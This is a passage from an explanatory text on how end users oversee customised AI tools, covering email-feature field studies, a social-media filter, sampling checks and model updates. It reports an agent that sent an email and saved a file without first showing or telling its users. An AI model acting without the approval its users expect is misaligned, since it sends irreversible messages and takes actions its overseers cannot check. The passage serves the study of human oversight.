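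The app should save the new rule in the button's description as well as in the code. Otherwise, if the user later asks for a friendlier message, the app might regenerate the button from the old description and bring the fault back. The app should also search the saved instructions for conflicts with the new rule. If it finds "count anyone who has made a payment", it can ask the user whether that instruction was meant only for the chart.

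Before switching the button on, the app reruns the test with the three invented members:

| Invented member | Has paid | Should get a reminder | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | In full | No | No | No |
| Ben | In part | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Cleo | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ben's result is now right, and the other two are unchanged. Dev, the invented member who received a full refund, would still get a reminder because the edit didn't address how the club wants to handle refunds.

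The app then compares the program and its data before and after the edit. Only the recipient rule and its description should differ, and the member list should be in the same order. If the order has changed again, the treasurer should restore the version from before the edit and find out why, because asking for the list to be sorted back would not fix the cause.

Finally, the app previews the recipients. The rule now selects 40 members, not counting the two people who have just joined. If the treasurer presses the button on the same day as the first mailing, the limit of one reminder a day blocks a second email to the 15 members who already received one, and the app emails the 25 whom the first version missed.

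## Overseeing a customised tool in daily use

Once a feature has passed its tests and is in use, the user has to decide how much attention it still needs, usually without seeing most of what it does.

### Eight people and their own inboxes

The email study by Sreedhar and colleagues followed eight people, aged 24 to 27, who used features they had requested. Six were students, one was a data scientist and one was a settlement analyst. They connected their own email accounts and used the assistant as their default inbox for three days.

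On the first day, the researchers demonstrated six example features and some that other participants had made. Each participant then described a recurring annoyance and asked for a feature to deal with it. After a draft and a review, the system installed the feature as a separate module that the participant could switch off. On the second day, participants could change their feature, and on the third they completed an interview and a survey.

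| Feature | Closest demonstration | Change on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Page of financial newsletters | Newsletter digest | Added filters for companies and regions |
| Apartment listings tracker | Newsletter digest | Added how many people had saved a listing |
| Job application tracker | Newsletter digest | Moved emails needing action to the top of the inbox |
| Newsletter page with upcoming events | Newsletter digest | Made it look more like the inbox |
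| Page of tasks from the project tracker Jira | Newsletter digest | Built a new feature that sorts an adviser's emails by project |
| Replies to students' course questions | Quick reply | Added a list of students who needed a group |
| Filter for robotics events | Category filter | None |
| Labels for emails with deadlines | To-do labels and a priority list | Corrected the deadlines and added time estimates |

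Every first feature closely resembled something from the demonstration, and five resembled the same newsletter digest. The study is therefore better evidence of how people adapt an example than of what they would invent. Nobody built a tool for checking on another feature, perhaps partly because none of the six demonstrations showed one.

On the second day, six people refined their feature, one built another feature, and one was satisfied and changed nothing. People wanted more as they used their features. For example, the person with the financial newsletters had already made four rounds of corrections on the first day, but wanted the filters only after reading the summaries for a day.

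The survey asked for ratings from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| The feature addressed the original motivation | 4.38 |
| I understand the feature | 4.38 |
| It behaved accurately | 3.75 |
| I am comfortable letting it run unsupervised | 3.88 |
| I worry about missing important emails | 1.88 |
| I am likely to use it in a month | 3.63 |

The eight participants rated their comfort with letting a feature run unsupervised slightly higher than its accuracy, but the gap amounts to one person choosing one point higher. The ratings still suggest that people will leave a feature running when they know it makes mistakes.

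Respondents' low worry about missing emails is harder to interpret, because someone who never sees a hidden message has no reason to worry about it. Asked in the survey for the worst thing the feature could do, three people named missing something, such as an apartment or a meeting, and a fourth wrote "Delete my emails." They could imagine a serious failure but apparently didn't expect one.

### Wrong deadlines, hidden messages and unchecked replies

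The deadline feature sometimes moved emails with no relevant deadline to the top of the inbox. Its user could see these emails and mark them as wrong, but wanted the feature to learn from those marks. The feature was still useful because it reminded the user of several forgotten deadlines. A real deadline that it failed to label would have been much harder to notice.

Several other features moved certain emails into a separate view, and participants feared that a filter might hide an email about a cheap apartment or a job interview. Sreedhar and colleagues report no such case, but they also don't report that anyone searched the filtered emails, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the filters worked.

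One participant made a feature that answered routine emails from students and did not check its replies. The paper calls this an auto-reply, but a screenshot shows a "Quick Reply" button inside each message, so it is unclear whether any reply went out without a click. A student may not recognise a wrong answer, in which case nobody will report it.

The study can't show how often any of this happens. Nobody independently counted errors or missed messages, and three days is too short to observe events that happen once a month. When the system got stuck, the researchers passed the participant's prompts to an outside coding agent, so people working alone would probably end up with fewer working features, or with worse ones. Sreedhar and colleagues describe the study as a probe of how people use such a system, and it serves that purpose well. It also fits the earlier experience with BlendScape,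 whose users needed ways to correct unpredictable scenes.

### Whether people check more when more is at stake

Sreedhar and colleagues suggest that users naturally adjust their oversight to the perceived stakes. Their main example is a person who didn't check replies to low-priority emails, but not having come across a bad reply yet would explain that behaviour equally well. The researchers didn't measure how often anyone checked a high-stakes feature, so they have no comparison.

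Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, offer a better test. They had 20 computer science students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send email. After each task, the students rated how much they trusted the agent, how much they wanted it to ask first, and how much they wanted to check the result:

| Task | Stakes, as set by the researchers | Trust | Wish for approval | Wish to check |
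|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in some files | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

People wanted approval least for the assignment check, even though it had the highest stakes, so stakes alone did not determine how much control they wanted. The email stood out because it reached another person and nobody could take it back. The wish to check results did not differ significantly between tasks.

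The email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't isolate which difference mattered. The agent had also just sent the email without showing it first, which all 20 students mentioned as a risk, and that surprise probably raised the rating. The ratings also measure what students wanted, and people may want to check something and still not do it.

Some people become careful only after a failure. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of 36 people who use language models regularly, describes one who unknowingly accepted a made-up function in working code and now limits the model to tasks that don't need complete accuracy.

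People also tend to judge the stakes for a whole category of messages, although the harm comes from a single one. Questions about course deadlines are usually routine, but one may come from a student in serious trouble. A user's sense of what matters is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much a tool should show. It seems safer to base the minimum oversight on what a feature can do, so that any feature that sends, deletes or hides things always leaves a record, however trivial the user considers the job. This matters most for end users, because the only people who told Fawzy and colleagues that they never checked generated code were non-developers.

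### A filter that shows what it hid

*Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer field study that tested several of these forms of oversight together. Nineteen people used a browser extension that hides unwanted posts on two Chinese social platforms. Users describe what they don't want to see, and language models check each new post against those rules. A hidden post stays in place under a semi-transparent cover, with one button to show the reason and another to restore the post. A user who disagrees can appeal, and the system then proposes a change to the rule, such as an exception for satire, for the user to approve.

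Over seven days of use, the extension hid 5,103 posts, and users successfully appealed against 181 of them. Zhang and colleagues count all the others as correctly hidden, which gives an accuracy of 96.5%. But someone who scrolls past a covered post hasn't confirmed that it should have been hidden. They report that a random audit supported the figures, but don't give its size.

In a separate test on 473 deliberately confusing posts that two experts had labelled, the system hid 132 posts, of which 52 (39%) should have stayed visible. Ordinary feeds contain easier cases, so the true error rate in daily use was probably well below 39%, but it could still have been well above the 3.5% that people appealed against.

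The log was more informative than the overall accuracy. Users appealed 18 of the 42 posts that one rule hid, but none of the 178 that the busiest rule hid, so anyone with the log can tell which rule to repair first. The log also showed that when the main model was unavailable, a simpler one took over and hid all 212 posts it handled. A user looking only at the feed might not have noticed the switch.

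More than half of the 746 rules hid at most two posts each, so a week of use gave little evidence about whether those rules worked. Manual actions per hidden post fell from 0.59 to 0.36 during the week. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as less work for the user, though people may also have tired of correcting the filter.

Corrections need to last, and the extension handles this in two ways. An appeal changes the rule itself. Users can also adjust a profile of their interests, which determines the posts the extension recommends with a star. Each adjustment shrinks to 65% of its previous size at every update, so only about 12% of it remains after five updates. The designers wanted to keep a passing mood from shaping the feed permanently. For the deadline feature in the email study, changing the rule would be better, since an email wrongly labelled as urgent today will still be wrongly labelled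 next month.

Eight of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest keeping a running record of such actions, but warn that people will ignore a record that is too detailed. For an end user, a line such as "Hid 14 messages today" with a link to the list is probably enough.

### Three months with agents

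*Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month field study in which seven experienced users of AI agents organised their own work on a digital canvas. Agents could edit notes and rearrange material, and users could review each change and keep or revert it. The participants made 43 canvases in total, the largest with 629 items.

One participant kept the instructions for the agent on the canvas, beside the software issues they applied to. Instructions in plain view are probably easier to update than ones stored in a settings page. Another participant asked an agent to sort interview findings into themes, judged the result too loose, and had it try again. Both examples show people directing an agent over time, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure the agents' errors or how often people reviewed changes, so the study can't show whether people still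 reviewed changes carefully in the third month. The weekly group meetings with the researchers may also have made participants more attentive.

Users notice some mistakes only later, for instance when somebody answers a badly worded email. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a two-week study in which a browser extension prompted eight Gmail users to reflect on a language model's help, first straight away and again after a related email event. A customised inbox could likewise prompt its user later to reflect on a reply it had written.

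### What thirty hidden messages can show

A user can check a filter by reading a random sample of what it hides. Suppose the treasurer adds a filter to the club's inbox that uses a model to judge each message and hides those it judges to need no answer. In the first month it hides 400 messages. The treasurer reads 30 of them, chosen at random, and finds that none needed an answer.

This doesn't mean that the filter makes no mistakes. If a share p of the hidden messages is wrong, the chance of drawing 30 without a single mistake is:

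(1 − p)³⁰

At an error rate of 5%, this is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, so a clean sample would be nothing unusual. At 10% it is 0.90³⁰, or 4%. The usual 95% standard rules out error rates at which a clean sample would have less than a 5% chance. A handy approximation for that limit, when a sample of n items contains no mistakes, is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

If a sample of 30 hidden messages contains no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/30, or 10%, so up to about 40 of the 400 hidden messages could still have been hidden by mistake. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 60 messages without a mistake, and 1% takes 300. If one of the 30 is a mistake, the limit rises to about 15%, and the treasurer should find out why the filter hid that message before drawing another sample.

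The app has to pick the messages at random, because the latest 30 might all come from one busy day. It should ask for the treasurer's answer before it shows the filter's reasons, as in the test with the invented members.

A low error rate among the hidden messages can still mean that the treasurer misses a large share of those that need an answer. Suppose 8 of the 400 hidden messages needed an answer, an error rate of 2%. If 50 other messages that needed an answer stayed in the inbox, the filter hid 8 out of 58, or 14%.

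Sampling works poorly for rare events with serious consequences. If the filter hides one message a year in which the landlord cancels the club's hall booking, a monthly sample will almost certainly miss it. A fixed exception works better, such as the filter never hiding anything from the landlord's address.

Users can combine samples from different months, so 30 clean messages a month would bring the limit down to 1% after ten months. This holds only if the filter and the mail stay much the same.

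### When the model behind a feature changes

The reminder button follows a fixed rule, so its code will treat the same payment records the same way next year, but the inbox filter depends on a model that usually runs on another company's computers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a model without changing the address that apps use to reach it, and rarely explain how its behaviour has changed. The filter may therefore start hiding different messages even though nobody has changed its code.

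In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured the effect of changing the model version while keeping the instructions the same, on a task similar to filtering. Models rated how relevant a passage was to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared the ratings with human grades. Switching from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of the judgements from right to wrong, compared with 28.0% when switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

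With a different set of instructions, that second change spoiled only 11.5% of the judgements, and overall accuracy rose slightly. General praise for a new model therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular feature will behave. Choosing whether to hide or show a message is easier than rating on a four-point scale, so the rates for an email filter could be lower.

A higher average score can hide new mistakes. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each, to separate real changes from chance. Even where the average score improved, the share of correct answers reliably fell by at least 20 percentage points on up to 8.3% of the questions. The researchers had picked tests on which the models were inconsistent, so everyday tasks may change less.

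Some of the decline was only in format. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small differences in presentation. A person would hardly notice such differences, but they might break a feature if its code expects the single word "hide" and gets a full sentence.

Keeping the old version, which programmers call pinning, delays the problem until the provider retires the model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code that developers had changed to move away from retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, although not all the apps had visibly broken by then. About 8% of the genuine moves involved a silent failure, such as an app for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on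 the changes mentioned a set of tests, though some developers may have run tests without mentioning them. End users are in a weaker position because they may not know that a feature calls a model.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases after every model update. Thirty saved messages with known answers would almost certainly expose a change as large as the 28% one. But if the new model spoiled only 2.3% of the judgements, there would be about a 50% chance (1 − 0.977³⁰) that at least one of the 30 was affected. The user also can't easily pick out the messages most at risk, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that predicts which cases will go wrong.

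A more thorough check would be to run the new model on all of last month's messages and compare its decisions with those in the log. The user then reads only the messages where the decisions differ. This needs no answers prepared in advance and works even after the provider has shut down the old model. It can't reveal mistakes that both models make, so the random samples are still necessary.

A customised tool also needs a new check when its incoming data changes. A newsletter may change its layout, or a club may start getting messages in a second language. The model will usually still return an answer that looks normal, so the failure is easy to miss. The user's needs also change. The participant with the apartment tracker expected to use it only while looking for an apartment. If forgotten, such a feature could go on sorting mail for years. The app could ask after a few months whether the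 user still wants the feature.

### The treasurer's button and the inbox filter

The treasurer now has two features that need different kinds of attention:

| | Reminder button | Inbox filter |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the decision | A fixed rule | A model, for each message |
| What the log records | The rule and who got an email | The decision, the reason and the model's version |
| Routine check | A warning if the number of recipients jumps | 30 hidden messages a month, drawn at random |
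| When to check again | The fee or the payment records change | The model, its instructions or the kind of mail changes |

Suppose the club raises its fee from $40 to $45, but only for people who join from now on. If the button compares everyone's payments with the new fee, the 160 members who had paid in full will appear to owe $5 each, even though neither the rule nor any payment has changed. The app can still stop the mailing, because the button is about to email about 200 people and, according to the log, has never selected more than 40.

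In the spring, the provider replaces the model behind the inbox filter. The app runs the new model on last month's 1,000 messages and finds 25 for which its decision differs from the one in the log. The treasurer reads those 25 and sees that the new model would hide a question from a member who wants to pay in instalments, so the treasurer adds a lasting exception for messages about payments. The monthly samples start again from zero because the earlier ones tested a different model.
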